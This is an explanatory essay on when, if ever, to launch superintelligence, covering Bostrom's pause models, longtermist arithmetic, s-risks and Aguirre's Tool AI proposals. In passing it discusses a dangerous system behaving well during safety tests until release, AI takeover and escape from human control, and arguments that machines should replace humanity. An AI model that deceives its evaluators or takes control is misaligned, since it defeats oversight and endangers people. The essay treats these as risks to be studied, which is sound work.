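The best pause is usually between a few months and a few years. If people could also bring AGI forward, they often should. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the risk is now 50 per cent, AGI would normally arrive in ten years and the risk would fall by 5 per cent a year until then. In the model, people do best by getting AGI immediately and pausing for 16 months before launch. The risk at launch is then 26 per cent, compared with 16 per cent if they waited the full ten years and then paused for 16 months.

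The length of the pause depends mostly on the assumed pattern of progress. Bostrom's main table for this model has 44 cases in which people should pause, and in 32 of them the pause ends exactly when a period of faster progress ends. He has good reasons to expect a burst of progress, but no evidence that it would last 4 or 16 months, or that it would be large enough to justify hurrying beforehand. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (October 2026), which cites version 1.0 of Bostrom's paper, examines uncertainty about how productive safety research is.

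The strategy also requires people to be able to stop after moving fast. One reader compared it to driving at a cliff and turning at the last moment. Bostrom observes that it is unclear which AI company is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A company with that lead might manage a four-month pause alone, but a 16-month pause would probably need an agreement with its rivals.

### What could safety tests add?

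A fixed launch date makes little sense if people can learn how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, Bostrom assumes that the risk when AGI first exists is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time they reduce the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its risk at that moment.

The average risk is 50 per cent at the start and 40 per cent by the first test. People should lower their estimate to about 24 per cent if the system passes and raise it to about 64 per cent if it fails. They launch early if it keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing.

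The tests improve the expected result in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by at most 4 per cent. In one, they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, they shorten the wait by two years and slightly raise the risk. Bostrom points out that real tests might help more by showing researchers what to fix.

Safety tests could also help much less than they do in the model. In the model, a dangerous system is always more likely than a safe one to fail a test, but a real dangerous superintelligence might behave well until its release.

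### What if medicine improves anyway?

People alive today lose less by waiting if they can live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, five years away, that would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent. People could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch, with about the same risk of death as they now face over ten years.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now and carries an 80 per cent risk. The best pause is 6.3 years at today's death rate. If the death rate immediately fell to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 if people also discounted the future at 1.5 per cent instead of 3.

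A critic on the forum objected that Bostrom models safety research in detail but never estimates how likely a treatment for ageing is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI might speed it up before full superintelligence arrives. He gave this possible speed-up as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. He also thinks a sudden change in death rates around the arrival of AGI would more likely be a rise than a fall, because new drugs need long trials while new weapons could spread quickly. If the death rate doubled, the best pause would be shorter.

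Another reader proposed cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died during the wait might still benefit. Bostrom thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve enough of the brain, but noted that hardly anyone uses them. The possibility should still make people somewhat more willing to wait. If everyone used cryonics and it had an even chance of working, about half as many lives would be lost by waiting, and the launch risk in the main example would fall from 19 to about 10 per cent.

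### Old and young, sick and healthy

The best launch date for the average person would suit few people exactly. Suppose that launching now carries a 50 per cent risk, and that this risk falls by 10 per cent a year. In the basic model, someone who can expect to live eight more years should want an immediate launch, while someone who can expect 60 should want to wait almost 13 years. By then, the first person would have only a one-in-five chance of still being alive.

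Even this understates the disagreement, because it spreads a young person's risk of death evenly over 60 years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has about the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Waiting 20 years would expose that person to roughly a 2 per cent chance of death, while the risk from the launch would fall from 50 to 6 per cent. Most healthy young people should therefore want a long delay purely out of self-interest.

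People who are poor, ill or unhappy have less to lose and could gain more from an early launch. Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that prioritarianism favours an earlier launch than simply adding up everyone's gains would. He also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to wait, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

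The argument depends on who counts as worse off. An 80-year-old has few years left, but has already had more life than a child who might be killed by an early launch. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. This view gives priority to the young and would make the optimal delay before launch significantly longer.

Bostrom rejects the view that extra years of life have little value, because people may see it that way only when those years bring illness and loneliness. Even now, most old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but someone can accept that and still think it is worse to die at 10 than at 80.

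The models also assume that everyone receives the new treatments. If only one person in ten received them, and nobody knew in advance who would, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the now-or-never cutoff would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. People who knew they would miss out would have no medical reason to accept any risk.

### How a pause could backfire

This doesn't mean governments should try to impose the best launch date. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help. If campaigners predicted a disaster that didn't happen, people might ignore later warnings. Badly written rules could add paperwork without improving safety.

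AI developers might also move to less careful countries or work in secret. If the rules exempted national security, more work would go to the military, with less public oversight and perhaps a greater risk of a coup. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat or accuse one another of cheating. Campaigners could also intensify the race they wanted to stop by drawing attention to AI's strategic importance.

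Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause. Developers could then build far more powerful systems as soon as it ended, before society had time to adjust to weaker ones. Meanwhile, people would still face the dangers of existing AI without the help of more advanced systems. A pause might cause a recession that made people and countries more hostile to one another. The campaign for a pause might also turn some supporters violent or lead AI companies to sideline their safety researchers.

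Finally, Bostrom worries that enforcing a pause could require an oppressive system of control, and that a temporary pause could become permanent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group of leaders may prefer to wait a few more decades.

A critic on the forum replied that many of the harms on Bostrom's list would come from failed pauses, since a successful one would also stop work on algorithms and would end only when people agreed it was safe to resume. That is a fair point about what campaigners want, but governments have to consider what they would actually get. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of the harms are, so the list can't show whether they outweigh the benefits of a pause. In his basic model, a well-run pause can cut the risk of extinction from 50 to 19 per cent, so the harms would have to be likely and severe to outweigh that benefit.

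Bostrom thinks the safest kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but would bring more of the dangers on his list. A worldwide ban might keep the work from moving elsewhere, but would be the most likely to become permanent. He sees some promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres are idle.

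### Would people really take a 97 per cent risk?

Bostrom explains in a footnote that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A forum reader pointed out that the simplest model would therefore favour killing 97 per cent of humanity if the other 3 per cent could live just over 1,300 extra years, which almost everyone would consider monstrous. The reader added that a 97 per cent chance of extinction is arguably even worse, because the 3 per cent who survived the killing could have descendants.

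Bostrom answered that the 97 per cent figure means only that life expectancy would rise at any lower risk, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The simple model leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years, so he added the other models. He also suggested that killing people at random could be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths were the same.

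His answer deals with the 97 per cent figure, but the objection also applies to his more cautious results. Launching at a 19 per cent risk has the same expected death toll as killing about 1.5 billion people. Someone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice those people for everyone else's benefit needs another reason to accept the gamble. One possible reason is that everyone would have the same chance of gaining from it, though many would not have agreed to take part.

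### Caring about more than one's own years

The most common objection was that Bostrom left out future generations. He did so deliberately and said so clearly in the paper and its subtitle. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the conclusions don't repeat that they consider only people now alive. For example, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that he means for someone who cares only about those people. Bostrom also wrote in the paper that it "becomes clear" that an early launch would raise life expectancy, while the forum edition has "becomes plausible".

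The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Readers may conclude that humanity should hurry, while Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström also notes that some of the models favour an immediate launch at a risk of 95 per cent. This is correct, but the basic model does so only if safety research makes no progress.

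Bostrom replied on the forum that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but that it could be part of a better theory, so its implications are useful to know. He conceded that people would probably quote the paper carelessly. The paper includes a warning that its analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, but readers could easily mistake the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for a policy recommendation.

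Even people alive today care about more than how long and how well they live. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that they want their children to be happy, the world not to end and their surroundings to make sense to them. Häggström thinks that, if asked, most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd.

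Bostrom expects the effects of concern for relatives roughly to cancel out. Grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. The wish for humanity to continue, by contrast, always favours more caution. He replied that this wish belongs in the separate analysis of existential risk that he had put off.

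Bostrom and Habryka also disagreed about how strongly people want humanity to continue. Bostrom argued that governments act more as if only their present citizens mattered than as if all possible future people mattered equally, since they spend far more on today's voters than on storing nuclear waste safely. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

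Even a little concern for humanity's survival would lead people to wait much longer before launching superintelligence. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, purely self-interested people would wait 8 months and could expect another 1,120 years of life. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 per cent, and could still expect another 1,008 years.

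## How does the comparison change when future generations count?

If future generations count, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive, and the loss from a delay of a few decades is tiny by comparison. It then seems better to build superintelligence late and carefully, unless another danger is likely to end humanity first. This argument assumes that the future will be long and good, and philosophers dispute both assumptions.

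The philosopher Derek Parfit asked in 1984 how much worse it would be if a war killed everyone instead of 99 per cent of people. On the person-affecting view, it would be only slightly worse. Parfit thought it would be far worse, because the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild and have descendants for perhaps a billion years.

Counting future generations changes how AI compares with a pandemic. A disease that spared one person in a hundred would leave about 80 million people to rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligence could stop any survivors from ever recovering. The two disasters might kill almost the same number of people, but far fewer people would be born after the second.

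Longtermism is the view that the far future should matter a great deal in today's decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, describes a strong version, in which the most important feature of the most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future.

### Why safety matters more than speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives people could create by settling the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives. If people used the stars to power computers that ran simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

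Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters more than hurrying, although these figures seem to suggest the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny share of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it.

Suppose a settled future would last until a billion years from now, every year of it would be equally good, and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of achieving it. The expected future is then 800 million good years. If a delay of d million years raised the chance to 81 per cent, the expected future would be 0.81 × (1,000 − d) million good years, which is more than 800 million if the delay is shorter than about 12 million years. Bostrom likewise calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

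By the same arithmetic, a 50-year delay loses one part in 20 million of the future. The expansion of the universe adds little to this loss, since Toby Ord calculated that only about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies moves out of reach each year. Fifty years of safety research would therefore be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk from superintelligence by only a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

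Most people now alive would die during those 50 years, so the best wait is much shorter on the person-affecting view. If AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months in Bostrom's basic 2026 model. In Damon Binder's model, which counts only humanity's survival, it is 65 years if other threats are small. For a longtermist, the main reason to hurry is that one of those other threats might cause a catastrophe first.

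Shulman and Thornley object that this kind of argument "overshoots" because it implies that people today should reduce existential risk even if they have to make extreme sacrifices. They think democratic governments can't base policy on that.

### The rule of the acceptable outcome

Bostrom had already proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok in 2002, which is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Nobody can remove every existential risk, so the worst case is always extinction. Someone who followed maximin would therefore give up on the future and enjoy the present.

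Under Maxipok, even a large upside is no reason to accept extra risk. Suppose that ordinary civilization is worth 100 and has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, while superintelligence offers a 50 per cent chance of a future worth 1,000. Superintelligence has the higher expected value, 500 against 90, but Maxipok favours not building it, provided that ordinary civilization counts as okay. Bostrom would say that a civilization that never develops much further isn't okay, because he counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

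*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that following Maxipok can mean choosing the worse option, even by longtermist standards. In its example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian control would make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. If the future is worth 100, the world government adds 1 by preventing extinction and subtracts 5 through authoritarian control, yet someone following Maxipok would still choose it.

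The essay grants that Maxipok would work if nearly all possible futures were either excellent or almost worthless, but doubts that they are. For example, several groups might divide space between them and use their shares well or badly, so the future could have almost any value. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum version of the argument, replied that most permanent arrangements bad enough to matter would probably destroy over 90 per cent of the future's value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. That reply defends the rule by making an "okay" outcome much harder to achieve. If a superintelligence spared everyone but made its owners permanent rulers, the outcome might well not count as "okay".

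### What if every century is dangerous?

Bostrom's arithmetic assumes that if humanity survives the present dangers, it will probably last a very long time. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers what happens if later centuries are just as dangerous as this one.

In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these chances together gives an expected future of (1 − r)/r centuries. The table shows what people gain by halving the risk in this century alone.

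| Risk per century | Expected future | With this century's risk halved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 4.5 centuries | Half a century |
| 2% | 49 centuries | 49.5 centuries | Half a century |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 999.5 centuries | Half a century |

When the risk is high, halving this century's risk is more likely to save humanity, but survival is worth less because another disaster will probably follow soon. The two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century to the expected future.

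If the risk is 20 per cent per century, lowering it by one percentage point this century is worth five years of human existence. If the risk is 2 per cent, the same reduction is worth 50 years. Bostrom's figure was ten million years. So in this model, people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to treat its survival as overwhelmingly important.

Thorstad also allowed the value of each century to grow. If civilization spread through space at a constant speed in every direction, its volume would grow with the cube of time. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, would then be worth about 60 times as much as the present century, a large benefit but still far below Bostrom's figures. If the risk were 0.2 per cent per century, cutting it by a tenth would be worth about 75 million times as much as the present century.

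Permanent reductions in existential risk help less than one might expect. In the forum discussion of Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper, a commenter considered an AI that cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent in every future century. The expected future would lengthen from four centuries to nine.

Thorstad still takes extinction seriously, because even one more century of human life is worth a great deal. But his model makes the longtermist's choice more like that of someone who cares only about people now alive. If humanity has only four centuries to lose, a failed superintelligence or a pandemic destroys far less.

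### The time of perils

The main reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a phrase Thorstad takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, people have gained the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it, and the risk will fall sharply if they survive long enough to learn. Ord, in *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, expects this period to last no more than a few centuries, because people will either reduce the risk or be destroyed.

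Thorstad accepts that this would restore much of the value of preventing extinction, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. His results for cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, measured in centuries of human life, are:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
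| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger will last only for a weekend, it makes sense to try very hard to survive it. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left. Even the risk in the bottom row is far higher than the one Bostrom assumed. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century.

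Thorstad doubts that anything will lower the risk that much. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad replies that a united humanity would take extinction perhaps only 20 times more seriously than separate countries do, since several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies will spend more on safety because they value extra consumption less and have more to lose. Thorstad answers that the greatest risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that new safety technology can be dangerous too. He also thinks that settling nearby planets would protect people from asteroids but not from a hostile superintelligence, which could follow them.

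### Could superintelligence end the dangerous period?

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the idea that AI could end the dangerous period, because the question is too large for his paper. But that idea may be the most popular reason for expecting the period to end, since a superintelligence with good goals might remove most of the other threats. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, adds that the risk from superintelligence itself comes largely from the transition to it, so people would not face it again every century.

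Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, lists 18 claims that this version of the argument might need. For example, the AI would have to be able to remove the other threats, stay aligned indefinitely and never fall under the control of people who would misuse it. If each claim had an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all 18 being true would be about 1 in 260,000. At 75 per cent each, it would be about 1 in 180. Bernard warns against taking these figures seriously, because an AI able to prevent pandemics would probably also be able to stop a rival, and some of the claims may be unnecessary.

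Thorstad has separately questioned whether AI will improve itself rapidly. According to Harris, Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and that one slow component can hold back a whole system. These doubts are weaker now, because by September 2026 Dario Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Even a superintelligence that arrived slowly could end the dangerous period, as long as humanity survived until then.

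Even a modest chance that the danger will end changes Thorstad's result. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose the risk has a 5 per cent chance of falling to 0.01 per cent per century after this one, and otherwise stays at 20 per cent. The expected future is then about 400 centuries instead of four, and lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 500 years instead of five. Nearly all of this value comes from the 5 per cent chance that the risk falls.

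In the discussion of Harris's summary, Wei Dai asked what could pose a 10 per cent risk to humanity in every century forever. He thought that an advanced civilization could build defences against all the dangers it knew about, unless defending against some of them took too many resources. His argument is a good reason to doubt a permanent 20 per cent risk, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is the only way to escape one.

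This matters for the gamble because humanity's future may be short without superintelligence. If the risk of extinction were 20 per cent in every century without it, and 0.01 per cent after a successful launch, people choosing between building it now and never building it should accept up to a 99.96 per cent risk of extinction (1 − 4/9,999). If the risk without superintelligence were 0.1 per cent per century, the cutoff would be 90 per cent. If people could make the world just as safe by other means, the cutoff would be zero, unless superintelligence also made the future better. Charles Jones's model has no other existential risks, which is why discounting the future less lowered his cutoff when AI brought wealth but no medical gains.

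These very high cutoffs apply only if people can't wait. If AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, Binder's formula implies that people who face a 20 per cent risk per century from other causes should still wait about 22 years, until the AI risk has fallen to about 2 per cent. The possibility of a safe future also makes preventing pandemics more valuable now, because a pandemic could kill everyone first.

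### Does anyone lose by never being born?

Longtermist calculations count every life that extinction prevents as a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that people have a moral reason to make others happy but no moral reason to create more happy people. Someone who is never born isn't deprived of anything, so nobody loses out if other galaxies stay uninhabited.

On the person-affecting view, superintelligence looks better than a pandemic because it could greatly lengthen the lives of the people it puts at risk. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that even a 1 per cent chance of living to enjoy such a future might be worth a great deal to someone alive today. This gives people who hold the view a reason to value speed as well as safety.

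The strict version of this view implies that a policy that left everyone miserable 300 years from now might harm nobody, provided their lives were still worth living. Few people accept this conclusion, but it follows because almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born. Bostrom pointed out that people in the far future would therefore usually owe their existence to our choices and could not be made worse off by them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

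Many philosophers therefore hold that it is wrong to create someone whose life will be dreadful, but not wrong to refrain from creating someone whose life would be happy. This makes the distant future relevant again, but only as a source of possible harm. Superintelligence then looks worse because, unlike a pandemic, it could create enormous numbers of minds that suffer, and any happy ones it created would count for nothing in its favour.

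### Futures worse than extinction

An s-risk is a risk of astronomical suffering, far more than Earth has ever contained. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued in 2017 that superintelligence could either cause such suffering or prevent it. A civilization might run huge numbers of conscious programs as cheap labour. An AI might simulate suffering creatures to study them, or two powerful AIs might each threaten to torture minds the other cared about. Bernard adds that settlers could take factory farms to other planets, and that even an AI that did exactly what people wanted could create unhappy digital slaves.

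Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing misery over creating happiness. In an invented example, superintelligence has an 89 per cent chance of a future worth 100, a 10 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 1 per cent chance of a future of mass suffering, worth −1,000. The expected value is 89 − 10 = 79. If suffering counts ten times as much, it becomes 89 − 100 = −11, which is worse than extinction. A pandemic that kills everyone can reduce the future's value only to 0, so on these views superintelligence is usually the more frightening threat.

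*Beyond Existential Risk* reaches a similar result without giving suffering any special weight at the start. Many people think that a world of a hundred billion free and happy people is close to as good as possible, so making it ten times larger would not make it nearly ten times better. But making a hell ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse. Humanity might reach about 10²² star systems. If there is a low limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad, even a one in 10²² chance that all of those systems will become hells makes humanity's survival bad in expectation.

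The essay presents this as a problem for the idea that good has a limit, not as advice to end the world. The probability is so small that nobody could rule it out, which makes it a poor basis for any decision. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a duty only to minimize suffering would require a ruler who could kill everyone painlessly to do so. Most people who work on s-risks reject that conclusion. They prefer to make the worst futures less likely, for example by winning legal protection for digital minds, and to cooperate with people who want humanity to survive.

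Refusing to build superintelligence also wouldn't remove every s-risk. If people settled space without it, they could still take suffering animals with them or enslave conscious machines built for simpler work. A well-designed superintelligence might be the best protection against this. For suffering-focused thinkers, the worst case may be an AI whose goals are almost right, because it would preserve minds like ours without treating them well. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with minds might replace them with paperclips. Partial progress on alignment could therefore reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of suffering that is worse than extinction.

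### Could machines be worthy heirs?

A superintelligence that wiped out humanity would itself survive, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would leave no civilization behind. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and welcomed the prospect of their taking over. The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in 2017, arguing that if people could create artificial beings with much better lives than their own, they should arrange for humanity to die out and leave the planet's resources to those beings.

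If such beings would have good lives, an AI takeover would destroy less value than a pandemic that killed everyone. For example, if the risk of takeover is 20 per cent and the machines' future would be worth a quarter as much as a good human one, the expected loss is the same as from a 15 per cent risk of such a pandemic. This applies only on the impersonal view, because the people the machines replaced would lose just as much either way.

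Critics doubt that the machines' lives would have any value. Even highly intelligent machines might not be conscious. Bostrom described a future full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them as "a Disneyland without children". Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values have many parts and that losing even one could ruin the future. For example, beings that never became bored might repeat one pleasant experience forever.

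Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that a machine's ability to suffer or be happy doesn't make it a good successor. People ought to treat a conscious AI well, but it might still use the galaxies for something worthless. This seems right, and it means that evidence of consciousness in an AI would not by itself make a takeover less of a catastrophe. An AI that people had carefully designed as an heir would be more likely to create something good than one that had escaped their control, because nobody would have chosen the escaped AI's goals.

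A pandemic that killed every human might not rule out a valuable future either. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that other species would probably survive such a biological attack, and Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, perhaps long enough for another intelligent species to evolve. Bernard mentions that aliens with values like ours might settle the space that humans would have used. A superintelligence with worthless goals could prevent both outcomes by taking Earth's resources and then spreading through the galaxy. If its own future were worth nothing, its takeover would be worse than the pandemic, even for someone who doesn't mind which species settles space.

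## Can the main benefits be had without superintelligence?

Weaker and more specialized AI could probably provide many of the medical and economic gains people hope for, but more slowly, and nobody knows whether it could end ageing. Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom mostly leave this option out of their models. They compare superintelligence with a world of ordinary growth and medicine, so every benefit AI could bring counts as a reason to accept the risk of superintelligence.

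The extinction risk worth accepting can depend heavily on what AI could achieve without superintelligence. In Jones's model, someone with γ = 2 would accept up to a 30 per cent chance of extinction for a singularity that brought wealth and halved the death rate. If specialized AI could safely halve the death rate, superintelligence would add only wealth, and the cutoff would fall to about 6 per cent. If specialized AI could achieve only half of that reduction, the cutoff would be 20 per cent.

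Bostrom's simplest model is much less sensitive to gains from specialized AI, because it assumes that people could live for 1,400 years with superintelligence. Treatments for individual diseases would provide only a small part of that benefit. If specialized AI raised people's remaining years from 40 to 60, the now-or-never cutoff would fall only from 97 to 96 per cent.

### Tools in place of a superintelligence

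The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping short of superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) traces the danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He calls systems that lack at least one of these properties, and that people can control, "Tool AI". A self-driving car is autonomous but lacks generality, while a very capable system that answers questions on any subject lacks autonomy if it can't act by itself.

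Aguirre argues that the world already has millions of biologists and doctors, who need better tools more than replacements. A good example of such a tool is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of its makers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and by his figure it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

Aguirre proposes four measures:

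- Developers would report any model that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total, or runs at more than 10¹⁸ a second.
- Governments would forbid more than 10²⁷ operations in total or 10²⁰ a second, and could adjust these caps later.
- Developers of systems with all three dangerous properties would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, and executives could sometimes face criminal charges. Safer designs would escape this stricter liability.
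- Developers would need licences, and for the most capable systems they would have to give numerical guarantees of safety before starting work.

The caps would be easier to enforce than most limits on software because so few companies make the hardware. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Chips could also contain locks that disable them unless a regulator keeps renewing their license.

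Aguirre admits that cures for all diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". He answers that if people wait until superintelligence is safe, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, whereas a failed launch could kill everyone. The claim that almost everyone will benefit holds for a wait of a few years but much less for several decades, because a large share of the people now alive would die first.

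### The call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 70,000 people have signed, about 5,000 of them through a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō.

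The first signatories came from across politics and public life. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry.

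The actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence unnecessary, because controllable tools could provide what people want from AI. But the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests that he wants its benefits later.

Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the statement doesn't define "safely" or specify who would judge whether scientists agree. The prohibition could therefore last five years or a hundred, and its length would greatly affect how much people now alive would lose.

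### Waiting for cleverer researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt, suggest using the time to make human researchers more intelligent, for example through genetic engineering. These researchers might be able to align a superintelligence, or at least recognize when a plan to align one wouldn't work. Humanity would still get the full upside eventually.

The difficulty is how long children take to grow up. An embryo selected or edited in 2030 would be 25 years old in 2055. At today's rate, more than 1.5 billion people would die in those 25 years, about as many as the expected deaths from launching superintelligence with a 19 per cent risk of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain without such a wait, so in their view waiting is clearly worth those deaths. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and cares only about people now alive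 could reasonably refuse to wait. A treatment that made adults more intelligent would shorten the wait, but nobody knows how to do that.

### Which parts of medicine need superintelligence?

A new treatment begins with an idea about what causes a disease. Researchers then design a drug, test it in cells and animals, and try it on people. After that, regulators have to approve it, factories have to make it and health services have to deliver it.

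Specialized AI has done best at designing drugs. Finding the cause of a disease needs broader knowledge, because the explanation may come from an unexpected field. The later steps, testing a drug and getting it to patients, depend much more on time and institutions than on better drug design. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease has to follow people for years to see who becomes ill. Antibiotics have been able to cure tuberculosis since the middle of the twentieth century, yet it still kills more than a million people a year.

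How much benefit is lost by relying on tools instead of superintelligence depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a treatment needs 5 more years of discovery and then 8 years of trials. Tools that double the speed of discovery would deliver it in 10.5 years, and a superintelligence that made the discovery at once would deliver it in 8, so patients would wait 2.5 years longer with tools. If a cure for ageing needs 50 years of discovery and the same 8 years of trials, it would take 33 years with tools and 8 with superintelligence, and patients would wait 25 years longer.

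Superintelligence might also shorten the trials. An AI that could predict which drugs will fail would prevent many wasted attempts. On the other hand, governments could use a delay to reform drug testing, and superintelligence would then produce cures faster once it arrived.

American life expectancy is now about 79. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected it to reach 85 by 2100 with slow AI progress and 95 with rapid progress. By those figures, life expectancy would rise less than half as much with slow progress as with rapid progress. Both forecasts are far short of the very long lives in Bostrom's models.

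Toby Ord doubts that superintelligence would be useful everywhere immediately. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he told Wiblin (2026) that a system trained in a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate who still lacks the experience to run a large company. He guessed that gaining that experience could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. This lag makes the benefits arrive later, but it doesn't reduce the loss from delaying the launch. If the benefits come ten years after the launch, launching a year later still postpones them by a year.

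### Why tools may not be enough

General systems have overtaken specialized ones in several fields. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two systems built for mathematics to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google reached gold. When AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, Ord was impressed that it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. A tool confined to one area could hardly have done that. Protein design is still a partial exception, since GPT-6.2 relied on specialized models for part of the work.

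Aguirre would allow general systems as long as they were passive or no more capable than people. But he concedes that improving one of the three dangerous properties tends to improve the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. Companies also have a strong reason to make it autonomous, because an AI that can finish a job alone is worth more than one that only gives advice. This is the weakest part of the case for tools, because even though the benefits may be separable in principle, a small change could still turn the safe product into the dangerous one.

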